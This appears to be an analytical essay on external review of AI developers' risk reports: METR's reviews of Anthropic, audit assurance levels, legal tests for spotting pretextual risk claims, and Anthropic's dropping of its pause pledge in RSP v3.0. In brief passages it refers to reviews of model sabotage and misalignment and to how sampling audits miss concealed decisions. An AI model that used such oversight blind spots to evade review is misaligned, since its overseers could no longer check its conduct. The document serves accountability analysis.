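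METR withdrew or downgraded several objections because of information that Anthropic shared privately and that never appeared in the report, so readers know that Anthropic had an answer but cannot judge it. In one case, Anthropic told METR that an experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated what the model could do. METR became slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the other experiments.

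### What a count of redactions misses

Even without redactions, a report can leave out most of the evidence it relies on. The section of the February report that METR reviewed in May had no specific redactions for METR to judge, but it relied heavily on private material, including internal test suites, the staff survey and monitoring for signs of faster research. Anthropic summarised some of this material and left out the rest. METR did not judge whether leaving it out was appropriate.

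Readers can see where a report has been redacted, but not where something has been left out. Zvi's opinion of Anthropic improved moderately after he read the August risk report, on the assumption that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers of the public version cannot check.

Developers could include in their reports a table of the important evidence they can and cannot discuss, as METR did in its November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. An entry might read "monitoring of research speed, six months of data, withheld as commercially sensitive". A reviewer could then check whether the table was complete, and readers would know how much of the argument they were taking on trust.

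The four tests would also give very different results for the November assessment and the March report. The redactions barely affected METR's conclusions in March, but in November they covered most of the evidence for its conclusions.

### Who controls publication

Anthropic held a general veto over the March and May reviews and the right to redact them, but it blocked neither. Nothing was missing from the May review, and in March METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from the previous model. But even an unused veto can influence a review, because a reviewer may soften a criticism to avoid provoking one. METR had some protection because it could say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so if Anthropic had blocked publication, people would have noticed that the review never appeared.

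The terms were different for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study published in May of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the four companies could veto the public report, and each received a courtesy draft a week before publication. However, each could redact or anonymise its own private information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without any announcement until it approved the use of its private information.

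An industry can look safer than it is if developers can withdraw from a study without the public knowing. Suppose six developers join a study, and two withdraw after learning that the findings will embarrass them. The public sees an accurate report on four developers and cannot tell that the two worst are missing. A reviewer could prevent this by naming all participants at the start, although some developers might then refuse to join.

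METR disclosed how its relationships with the companies affected its reviewing. It challenged redactions only when it had a fairly strong case, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, but companies give it access to their models and free use of them for evaluations, research and engineering. A company that disliked a review could therefore hurt METR by withdrawing that access, even though it doesn't pay METR.

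Anthropic offered better terms in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff were beginning to receive access similar to an employee's. Six of them have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that METR may describe any redaction in general terms and say whether it was justified.

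METR is the only evaluator so far with these rights. Anthropic has two lower tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic compares the top tier to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the state and a bank cannot send them away, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

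METR carried out the heavily redacted November assessment under an agreement that let Anthropic redact any non-public information, so it did not test the new October terms. The assessment began before those terms, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described it as separate from them, according to ETV Bharat. Evidence about what is speeding up research does not obviously fall into any of the narrower categories in the October terms, so the first assessment under them should show how narrow they are in practice.

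### Reviews that arrive after the release

The March review appeared five weeks after the release of Opus 4.6, and the May review about three months after. Neither could have influenced the decision to release the model. METR received the sabotage report six days after customers got access to the model.

After a late review, a company can still restrict a model that is already on sale or correct its methods before releasing the next one. Waiting also produces evidence. METR, for example, counted months of uneventful public use in one model's favour. But gathering this evidence exposes the public to the risk under review.

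The March review took 29 days from receipt to publication, including eight days for Anthropic to check it. A developer that wanted such a review before release would have to finish its risk report about a month in advance and then avoid major changes to the model. Reviewers who already work inside the company could shorten the review, because they would know the tests and the staff before the final report arrived.

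### When Anthropic must commission a review

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, calls this a very high bar. A report is significantly redacted if readers of only the public version could not meaningfully decide whether to agree with its conclusions.

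The second condition makes sense because outsiders can examine a complete report for themselves. But Anthropic decides whether the first condition is met, and it may be least able to judge this when a review would be most useful. If it is wrong about the threshold, it will also be wrong about whether it needs a reviewer. Anthropic said the models of 15 July were below the threshold, while METR thought it plausible that they were above it.

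The decision about redactions is less concentrated, since the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted. On 29 April 2026, Anthropic also gave the Trust power to request an external review of any risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers. The Trust can use this power even if the company thinks no model has crossed the threshold. However, the review may be private, in which case the public may learn nothing from it.

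For a compulsory review, Anthropic must send the report to the reviewer within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and ask the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. It may withhold only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

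The Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report when it came out. Zvi thought it should request one next time at the latest. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* listed an outside audit and disclosure of an incident that Anthropic had redacted from the report among the things that would settle the doubts it raised.

METR reviewed two sections of the August report anyway. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic again held a veto and again removed nothing. The review appeared on 20 October, 14 weeks after the date of the models it covered. METR's review of the section on automated research followed on 5 November and drew on much more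 private data.

It may be unclear whether the compulsory review applies to the next risk report, due by February 2027. The policy defines "highly capable" model by model, but when Anthropic determined in November that it had met the research threshold, it based that judgement on future models and the overall pace of progress. Anthropic could remove the doubt by treating its determination as sufficient to require the review, or the Trust could make the question irrelevant by requesting one.

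### How much an audit can establish

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a more regular system, in which independent auditors would examine whole companies instead of single models. They would check a developer's safety claims against private evidence and assess its practices against its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. Each audit would have one of four assurance levels, so that readers knew how far to rely on it:

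| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Usually a few weeks | Tests of a model from outside, plus some private information | Obvious dangerous abilities and glaring gaps in safeguards |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, company documents and staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice |
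| 3. High | Years | All models, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception serious enough to matter |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible. By these definitions, the March review of Opus 4.6 resembles the first level. METR's November assessment, which drew on 11 weeks of internal data and interviews, is closer to the second, though it covered only one kind of risk.

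At the lower two levels, auditors are better at finding mistakes than fraud because they assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. At the second level, they also assume that the areas they sample represent the rest. If a company skipped its safety review for four of 200 release decisions, an auditor who examined 20 decisions at random would have about a 65% chance of missing all four. Examining 100 would cut that chance to about 6%. But if the company left the four decisions off the auditor's list, the auditor would miss them even after checking every decision on it.

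Under the proposal, auditors would also state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when one of them stopped being true. To protect their independence, auditors would disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving to or from an AI company. Standard terms would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a separate body would oversee the auditors. Several of the paper's authors, including three at METR, work for organisations that might carry out such audits, so they have a professional interest in the proposal.

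### Auditing the procedure and auditing the conclusion

An auditor can check a company's procedure, meaning whether it followed its own rules, such as publishing on time and getting the right signatures. The auditor can also check whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion. Anthropic's February risk report could have passed an audit of procedure and still failed an audit of its conclusion, since METR found the evidence inadequate. A company could also miss a deadline and still be right about the risk.

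Procedure is easier to audit consistently, because two auditors will usually agree on whether an executive signed a document but may well disagree about whether a safety case is convincing. But audits of procedure alone have the weakness that Haddon-Cave criticised in military audits. Brundage and colleagues' example of a second-level finding combines both kinds of audit, with auditors reproducing the company's capability tests and confirming that it followed its release procedure.

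The law currently puts more weight on disclosure and procedure. Under California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new advanced model, it must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though it does not have to involve any. It may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith, so an honest and reasonable mistake does not break this rule.

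The European Union's Code of Practice goes further on outside evaluation. Developers that sign it agree to give the EU's AI Office a detailed risk report on each of their most advanced models, though the public may see only a summary. They also agree to have independent evaluators test each model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it lets the European Commission demand documents from developers and evaluate models itself. In the United States, six companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September and promised to work with external auditors or evaluators, but that promise is not legally enforceable.

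## Tests for telling a genuine risk factor from a pretext

An outside reviewer can confirm that a danger is real without learning whether it was the reason for a decision. For example, a city's transport agency might suspend its contract with a company whose AI model plans bus routes, saying the model could leak passengers' travel records. The company might point out that its chief executive had criticised the mayor in a newspaper a week earlier. Engineers can test whether the model leaks records, but establishing why the agency acted requires different evidence.

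The possible answers combine in four ways:

| | The agency acted because of the risk | The agency acted for another reason |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is real | Genuine risk factor | Real risk used as cover |
| The risk is not real | Honest error | False risk used as cover |

Technical experts are least able to detect a pretext when the cited risk is real, because every test they run supports the agency. Exposing the pretext also does not by itself show that the suspension should end. If the model does leak records, passengers need protection whatever the agency's motive was. Similar problems arose when Anthropic went to court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a risk.

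Someone who cites a risk that turns out not to exist may have made an honest mistake, and even proving that they lied does not establish their real motive. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks*, a shift commander sued a halfway house for racial discrimination after it demoted and then dismissed him. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he did not automatically win if the judge or jury rejected the employer's stated reasons. An employer might invent a reason to hide a personal grudge or an embarrassing mistake rather than discrimination.

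### Is the risk real?

Even without an agreed measure, whoever asserts a risk can describe how the harm would happen. They might say, for example, that staff enter travel records, the model stores them, and another customer retrieves them. An engineer can check each of those steps, which isn't possible with a claim like "the company cannot be trusted" because it doesn't describe how harm would occur.

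A path to harm can be convincing without measurements. In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), an aircraft manufacturer had refused to rehire a mechanic who had blocked a road to its plant during a protest. An appeals court gave this reason little weight because it was "subjective". The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It accepted that predicting someone's attitude to work from past conduct is "resistant to empirical proof", but found the refusal rational because the conduct was serious and aimed at the company.

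The agency should also say what evidence would count against the risk. It could plant 1,000 fake travel records in the system and agree beforehand to lift the suspension if testers fail to extract any of them. Very broad factors, such as reputation risk in bank supervision, make this difficult because a supervisor can fit almost any event to them.

Australia banned fresh, chilled and frozen salmon from Canada on health grounds. Canada complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules require a scientific basis for such bans. According to *Dispute Settlement*, Canada's account of the case, a WTO panel found in June 1998 that Australia had not based the ban on a risk assessment and had maintained it without scientific evidence.

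Finally, the agency should be able to name a measure that would reduce the harm, and its decision should be such a measure. If it suspends the contract but leaves two years of travel records on the company's servers, it has done little about the leak. It may have acted carelessly, or the leak may not have been its main concern.

How far a measure must reduce a risk depends on how much risk the decision-maker will accept. Under the WTO's agreement on health measures, each importing country sets its own acceptable level of risk. In Australia's appeal, the WTO Appellate Body held that a country need not express this level as a number, but must define it clearly enough to tell whether another measure would meet it. If the definition is too vague, WTO panels may infer the level from the measure the country applies.

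Australia had said that it wanted to reduce risk to "very low levels", though not to zero, while a complete ban allowed no risk. The Appellate Body judged Australia by its stated aim. Inferring the aim from the ban would have assumed that the ban matched the aim, which was part of what the judges had to find out.

### Unlike treatment of like cases

Courts rarely have a confession, so they look for circumstantial signs that a stated reason was not the real one. In the *McDonnell Douglas* case, the sign was a comparison. The company laid off Green, a black civil rights activist, in 1964 during a general reduction in staff. He protested that the dismissal and the company's hiring practices were racist. He was then arrested for taking part in a "stall-in", in which protesters planned to block access roads during the morning rush. When the company advertised for mechanics in July 1965, Green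 applied. It turned him down, citing the stall-in and a later protest in which somebody had chained a door shut.

The U.S. Supreme Court held that Green first had to show that he belonged to a racial minority, that he was qualified, and that the company rejected him and kept looking for people with his qualifications. The company then had to state a lawful reason, which it did. Green was then entitled to a fair chance to show that this reason was a pretext. The Court thought the most relevant evidence would be that the company had kept or rehired white employees who had done something of comparable seriousness. An employer may refuse to hire people who illegally disrupt its business, but only if it applies that criterion to all races. The Court sent the case back for trial without deciding whether the company's reason was a pretext.

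This kind of comparison is persuasive because it holds the stated reason constant. If a white employee and a black employee both blocked the road and only the white one got his job back, blocking the road cannot explain the difference. In the invented example, a reviewer would look for another supplier whose system leaks the same kind of records but whose managers have said nothing about the mayor. A supplier that holds only timetables would be a poor comparison because leaking them would harm nobody.

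Comparison is harder when the criterion is itself a judgement. *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) concerned a bank that had refused four promotions to Watson, a black employee. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the bank had about 80 employees and no precise, formal criteria for these jobs. It relied on supervisors who knew the candidates and the work, and all the supervisors who turned Watson down were white. Without a written criterion, nobody could check whether they had judged her by the same standard as the other candidates.

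The justices allowed employees to challenge a subjective system through statistics about its effects, without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. Four of them worried that employers would struggle to defend such systems, because impressions can't be backed by the kind of evidence that supports objective criteria such as tests. They expected high standards of proof to keep the rule from discouraging legitimate practices. A skewed pattern is therefore a good reason to examine a subjective factor, but it is weaker evidence of pretext than a close comparison, because supervisors can share a bias that none of them has noticed and still be sincere about their reasons.

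In the salmon dispute, the panel's finding of a disguised trade restriction also depended on unequal treatment. The panel found that Australia demanded, without justification, much more protection from some risks than from others. It also doubted whether Australia controlled the movement of salmon within the country as strictly as it controlled imports. The WTO Appellate Body thought these doubts did not "carry much weight" but could still count. It rejected one of the panel's three "additional factors" but upheld the other two and three "warning signals", which together were enough to support the finding.

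### Timing and departures from normal practice

In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court listed several kinds of evidence that can reveal a discriminatory motive: a decision's effect, its history, the events that led to it, departures from normal practice, and what officials said at the time. The case concerned a Chicago suburb that refused in 1971 to rezone 15 acres for 190 homes for people on low and moderate incomes. The homes would probably have been racially integrated, and only 27 of the suburb's 64,000 residents were black. The Court found too little evidence of a discriminatory motive in this case.

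The sequence of events favoured the village. It had reserved the area for single-family homes since 1959, when it first adopted a zoning map. The Court said it would have been "a far different case" if the village had allowed apartments there until it learned of the plan and then changed the rules. It cited an earlier lawsuit against Lackawanna, New York, which had halted new housing developments and rezoned land as a park shortly after learning of plans for low-income housing. Such timing is persuasive evidence of a pretext because the stated concern was present all along, but the city acted on it only after learning of a project it didn't want.

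A decision can depart from normal practice in its procedure or its substance. The village followed its usual procedure and held two extra hearings, partly to help the developer answer questions. It seemed "curious" to the Court that nobody had asked the village's planner for his opinion, but the plaintiffs had not shown what part he usually played, so the Court couldn't tell whether leaving him out was unusual. To identify a departure, a reviewer therefore needs a record of how similar decisions were normally made.

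A substantive departure occurs when the factors a decision-maker usually considers important strongly favor the opposite decision. The Court's example was the city of Lawton, which refused to allow dense housing on the site of a former school although all the surrounding land was zoned for it. The city's current and former planning directors both testified that there was no planning reason to refuse. Arlington Heights, by contrast, had a policy of allowing apartments mainly as a buffer between houses and shops or factories. The village had adopted the policy in 1962, long before the developer arrived, and had used it to reject other proposals, though not with perfect consistency.

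The refusal arguably weighed more heavily on minorities, who made up 18% of the area's population and 40% of the income groups eligible for the homes. The Court treated such an effect as a starting point for an inquiry into motive, and as decisive on its own only in rare cases where nothing but race could explain the pattern.

### A reason that appeared late

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the US Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. The only reason he gave was that the Department of Justice had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which prohibits racial discrimination in voting.

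Internal documents later showed that Ross had begun working towards the question about a week after he took office in 2017. Nothing suggested that he had the Voting Rights Act in mind. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as his task to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office at the Department of Justice to request the question, though neither enforces the Act. The Justice Department's civil rights division expressed interest only after Ross had contacted the Attorney General himself. Its letter of request then drew heavily on contributions from Ross's staff and advisers.

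In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices concluded that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census seemed "contrived". They found nothing improper in any single step, since officials may take office with policies already in mind, ask other departments for support, and have lawyers look for a legal basis. A court also may not reject a stated reason merely because the official had others. The mismatch between Ross's explanation and the whole record persuaded the majority. He had said he was responding to a routine request from another department, but his own staff had gone to great lengths to obtain that request.

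A different majority in the same case held that the evidence before Ross reasonably supported adding the question. The decision was therefore defensible on its stated ground, but the Court refused to accept the explanation. A reviewer might do the same when an official uses a real risk as a pretext. Four justices disagreed about the evidence. They thought the question would make the count less accurate and that the decision was unreasonable whatever Ross's motive.

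Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for himself and two colleagues, offered an innocent explanation for each sign of pretext. Ross's staff may have approached other departments only because they thought citizenship data would also be useful for security and immigration. Five other lawyers at the Department of Justice had reviewed the letter. After hearing from the Census Bureau, Ross had asked for a new option that combined his preferred approach with the Bureau's. In Thomas's view, the evidence proved at most that Ross had additional reasons he did not state. If two readings are equally plausible, he argued, judges should believe the official.

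Australia's reasons for banning salmon also changed. Australia published a draft risk analysis in May 1995, and Canada complained that a later version backtracked from the draft's conclusions. A changed conclusion is weaker evidence of a pretext than a reason that staff went looking for, because drafts are meant to attract criticism. The change is more suspicious if the people who made it cannot say which new evidence or argument persuaded them.

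### Refusing a milder measure

Someone worried about a particular harm should welcome a less burdensome way to prevent it. After requesting the census question, the Department of Justice declined to meet the Census Bureau to discuss other ways of getting the data. The majority took this as a sign that the department had little interest in the data itself. Thomas replied that the officials may have expected the meeting to be useless, since the Bureau's staff wanted to talk them out of the request.

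The WTO has a more exact version of this test. A health measure restricts trade more than necessary if an alternative meets all three of these conditions:

- It is reasonably available, considering technical and economic feasibility.
- It achieves the level of protection that the country has chosen.
- It restricts trade significantly less.

Australia's final report listed five options for imported salmon. The strictest was heat treatment, and the mildest required only that exporters gut the fish. A WTO panel found that a milder option would have been enough. The WTO Appellate Body reversed that finding because the panel had compared the options with heat treatment, when the measure in dispute was a complete ban. The Appellate Body's conclusion that the ban was a disguised trade restriction did not depend on the reversed finding.

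The same test could apply to the transport agency. Suppose the company offers to remove passengers' names and card numbers before giving the records to its model. If this takes a week and reduces the risk to a level the agency accepts from other suppliers, refusing the offer is a strong sign of pretext. If it takes a year, or if somebody could still identify passengers from their journeys, refusing is only weak evidence of pretext.

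### Decisions with more than one motive

In *Arlington Heights*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that public bodies rarely act for a single reason, so it did not ask whether an improper purpose was the main one. Citing *Mt. Healthy City Board of Education v. Doyle*, it described a two-step test. The challenger must first show that the improper purpose was a motivating factor. The decision-maker must then prove that it would have made the same decision without that purpose. If it does, the court leaves the decision in place, because the improper purpose did not cause the harm. The challengers in *Arlington Heights* failed at the first step, so the village did not have to attempt the second.

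In the invented example, suppose the agency's five-member board voted 4–1 for the suspension. If two of the four cared only about the leak and two only about the newspaper article, the suspension would have failed 3–2 without the improper motive. If three of the four cared about the leak, it would have passed anyway.

People usually cannot separate their own motives, and a board member who is asked afterwards has an incentive to cite the leak. Past decisions are better evidence. If the agency suspended nine of the last ten suppliers with a similar leak, it would probably have suspended this one even without the article. If it suspended only one of the ten, the article probably made the difference. The penalties should be compared too. If the agency suspended the nine suppliers for 60 days but banned this one permanently, its record is evidence that it would have acted without the article,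 but not that it would have imposed a permanent ban.

The consequences also depend on what the other motive was. In constitutional law, judges stop deferring to officials once racial discrimination is a motivating factor. In the census case, by contrast, the justices accepted that unstated political considerations routinely influence agencies' decisions. An AI company's wish to protect its profits is usually lawful too. But if the company hides that wish behind a safety argument, outsiders cannot retrace the decision, even if the company would have done the same thing for safety reasons alone. A decision can therefore pass the same-decision test even though its explanation was dishonest, because the test is about causes.

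### Combining the signs

Each sign can point towards a pretext without proving one. A reviewer can combine the signs using Bayes' rule, by estimating the odds of a pretext before looking at the evidence and then multiplying those odds by a likelihood ratio for each sign. The ratio is the share of pretexts in which the sign occurs, divided by the share of genuine decisions in which it occurs.

Suppose one in five suspensions like the transport agency's is a pretext, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. The reviewer finds three pieces of evidence, with these invented frequencies:

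| Evidence | Share of pretexts | Share of genuine decisions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's early emails do not mention the leak | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| A supplier with a similar leak kept its contract | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| The agency first gave the company time to fix the leak | 40% | 80% | 1/2 |

The posterior odds are:

1/4 × 3 × 2 × 1/2 = 3/4

Odds of 3 to 4 correspond to a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such suspensions, 200 are pretexts and 800 are genuine. All three pieces of evidence would appear in 200 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 24 of the pretexts and 800 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 32 of the genuine decisions. Pretexts are therefore 24 of the 56 matching cases, or 3/7.

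The probability of a pretext has more than doubled, but a genuine decision is still more likely. That would justify asking the agency for its full records, but not accusing it of lying. In the census case, the U.S. Supreme Court similarly held that the trial judge should at first have ordered the government only to complete its official record, and that the new documents then justified most of the further investigation.

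Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signs are independent within each group, meaning that among pretexts, or among genuine decisions, one sign does not make another more likely. Suppose the reviewer notices that the minutes of the agency's meetings do not mention the leak either, and multiplies by another 3. The odds rise to 9 to 4, and the probability to 69%. But if a secretary compiled the minutes from the emails, the second gap follows from the first and adds no information, so the correct probability is still 43%. If the secretary had some other sources, the second gap might deserve a ratio of 1.2, which would give about 47%. Critics who list ten suspicious facts may have found only three or four independent ones.

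As with tests for dangerous models, the result also depends on the starting odds. With the same three pieces of evidence, a reviewer who began by thinking that half of such suspensions were pretexts would put the probability of a pretext at 75%, while one who began at 5% would put it at about 14%. Two fair-minded people who trust officials to different degrees may therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same record.

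No one has measured the real ratios, and doing so would be hard. A researcher would need a collection of decisions known to be pretexts, but most known pretexts are ones that somebody concealed badly. The calculation is more useful for showing which assumption a suspicion depends on than for deciding whether the suspicion is correct.

### Where the tests go wrong

Honest decisions can produce every one of these signs, and someone who knows the tests can avoid most of them:

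| Sign | How it arises honestly | How a careful pretext avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlike treatment | The cases differ in a way nobody wrote down | The agency also suspends a supplier it does not mind losing |
| Suspicious timing | The leak report and the article came out in the same week | The agency waits three months |
| Late or changing reason | Staff discussed the problem and found a better argument | Officials agree on the reason before anyone writes an email |
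| Unusual procedure | An emergency left no time for the usual steps | The agency completes every step after making up its mind |
| Refusal of a milder measure | The alternative is slow or unreliable | The agency declares a tolerance so low that no alternative meets it |

A tidy record is therefore only weak evidence of an honest decision. In Arlington Heights, the official minutes dealt almost entirely with zoning, which helped the village. Officials who wanted to exclude black residents and knew not to say so could have produced similar minutes. The trial judge also barred the plaintiffs from asking board members about their motives when they voted. The census documents emerged only after Ross filed an extra memo disclosing that he had been considering the question for some time. That memo led the plaintiffs to demand the rest of the record, and the government eventually agreed to add more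 than 12,000 pages. If an official in his position had not made that disclosure, his explanation might have held up.

Thomas feared the opposite error and warned that opponents of almost any important decision could now allege a pretext and use the courts to delay it. His example was a 2015 decision by the Federal Communications Commission to regulate internet access more strictly. A dissenting commissioner said the agency had changed its position only because President Obama had told it to. Thomas thought this evidence resembled the evidence against Ross, so anyone who welcomed the census ruling should ask whether they would have accepted the same argument against a policy they liked.

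Investigating a pretext can also take years. Canada began its case against Australia's salmon ban on 5 October 1995, according to the Australian foreign ministry's summary (DFAT, *Australia*). Australia did not lift the ban until 19 July 1999, and Canada then challenged the guidelines that replaced it (Taylor 2000, *The WTO Panel Decision on Australia's Salmon Import Guidelines*). An AI developer could replace a model several times in that period.

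Strict tests may also discourage officials from acting on real risks that are hard to measure. An official at the transport agency might have good reason to think that a supplier's staff are careless with data, but no statistic to prove it. If she expects a court to distrust any subjective reason, she may do nothing, or use a late invoice as a pretext because she can document it. The U.S. Supreme Court reduced this danger in Green's case by accepting a prediction that nobody could prove, while letting Green show that the company applied it unequally.

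A mild remedy reduces the harm from mistaking a genuine risk factor for a pretext, or the reverse. In the census case, the justices sent the decision back to the Department of Commerce for a better explanation without holding that the question itself was unlawful. The transport agency could likewise keep the travel records away from the model while officials who had no part in the first decision reconsider the suspension. If the original officials reconsider it, they may just write a more careful pretext.

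## Judging AI developers' own stated reasons

AI developers give safety reasons for many decisions, and these decisions often help them commercially too. A company can keep selling newer models if it drops a promise to pause. Withholding a model means giving up revenue, but the company may gain a reputation for caution and free its computers for other work. Since a developer can benefit from either choice, the benefit alone is weak evidence of its motive.

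The tests for pretext still help, although outsiders seldom see internal documents like those in the census case. Outsiders usually have only the published policies, their dates, and the explanations that came with them.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. Anthropic replaced it in February 2026 with version 3.0, which has no such commitment.

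| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold | It treats the model as having crossed | The threshold for automated research applies only once Anthropic determines that a model has crossed it |
| The required protections are not ready | It uses equally strong temporary measures. If it has none, it withdraws the model or deletes its weights. It also pauses training of equally capable models until security is adequate | It must delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors |
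| Rivals have weaker protections | It might lower its own requirements | It does not promise to follow its recommendations for the industry alone |
| The public wants to check | It releases key material on its evaluations | It publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals |

The change in how Anthropic treats uncertainty may matter as much as the loss of the pledge. Version 2.2 required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, so uncertainty counted against it. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can proceed despite being uncertain. The two versions could therefore lead to different decisions about borderline cases such as the models of July 2026.

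Version 3.0 attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic and had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, gave a fuller defence in a personal capacity. He thought the old policy had put pressure on staff to find that models were below its higher thresholds. If they declared that a model had crossed one, Anthropic might have had to stop work alone, which would have hurt the company badly and done the public little good. He had felt this pressure himself, though he did not think that anyone had made an unreasonable call. In his view, staff would find it easier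 to write an honest report if it carried no automatic penalty.

He also argued that the original policy had misjudged how evidence of danger would arrive. Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that its models gave novices little help with biological weapons. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer could spend years without evidence strong enough to reassure people or alarm them. He expected that if Anthropic paused alone in the current political climate, it would look alarmist and energise its competitors, who would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit.

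Karnofsky's last main argument was that targets work better when they are achievable. The old policy had pushed Anthropic to build better defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help, and that goal was difficult but achievable. The higher thresholds seemed to require security against theft by governments. He saw no way to reach that level within about two years without something close to a long pause, so the target was producing distraction instead of effort.

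Critics argue that a promise is valuable because it still binds when keeping it becomes difficult. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The old safety levels constrained Anthropic, or at least forced it to admit when it had not done what it said. Now the company promises to make a strong argument and also decides which arguments are strong. Nothing in the policy automatically stops a release. thezvi also worries that a company with no duty to pause will lose the practical ability to pause. Version 2.2 had required exercises to prepare for incidents, including a pause in training.

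Critics can use Karnofsky's point about pressure against him. If a company cannot be trusted to measure a danger accurately when the result might stop its work, an outside body could measure it instead. Removing that consequence would also protect the measurement, but it would remove much of the reason for measuring. Karnofsky would answer that no outside body was ready to do this, and that a pause could be the wrong response even to an accurate measurement. The first reason weakens as outside evaluators gain access to Anthropic's systems, but the second applies no matter who does the measuring.

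### Was it a broken promise, a pretext or neither?

A company can break a promise for exactly the reason it gives, so critics who accuse Anthropic of breaking its word can be right even if its explanation was sincere.

The old text gives each side some support. Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Stelling and colleagues quote a clause under which Anthropic might lower its requirements if rivals were less careful, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anyone who read that clause knew that the pledge had an exception. But in version 3.0 Anthropic describes its earlier commitment as one made "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". If Anthropic itself remembered the pledge as unconditional, it is understandable that outsiders read it that way. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic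 was responsible for giving that impression.

The timing is ambiguous as well. Karnofsky said he began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it happened, so he did not invent the idea at the last minute. But version 2.2, published three months after he started, still had the public commitment in its first paragraph. Anthropic may have had no plan to adopt one employee's proposal, but readers in May 2025 could not have known that a senior figure in the policy's development already wanted to drop the pledge.

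Karnofsky also said that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. In November 2026 the company determined that it had met its research threshold. The nearest equivalent in version 2.2 required, at a minimum, security that could stop state-backed thieves, so keeping the old policy could have been very expensive. A company would have rewritten the policy before reaching the threshold whether it wanted to avoid the expense or sincerely thought the requirement was a mistake.

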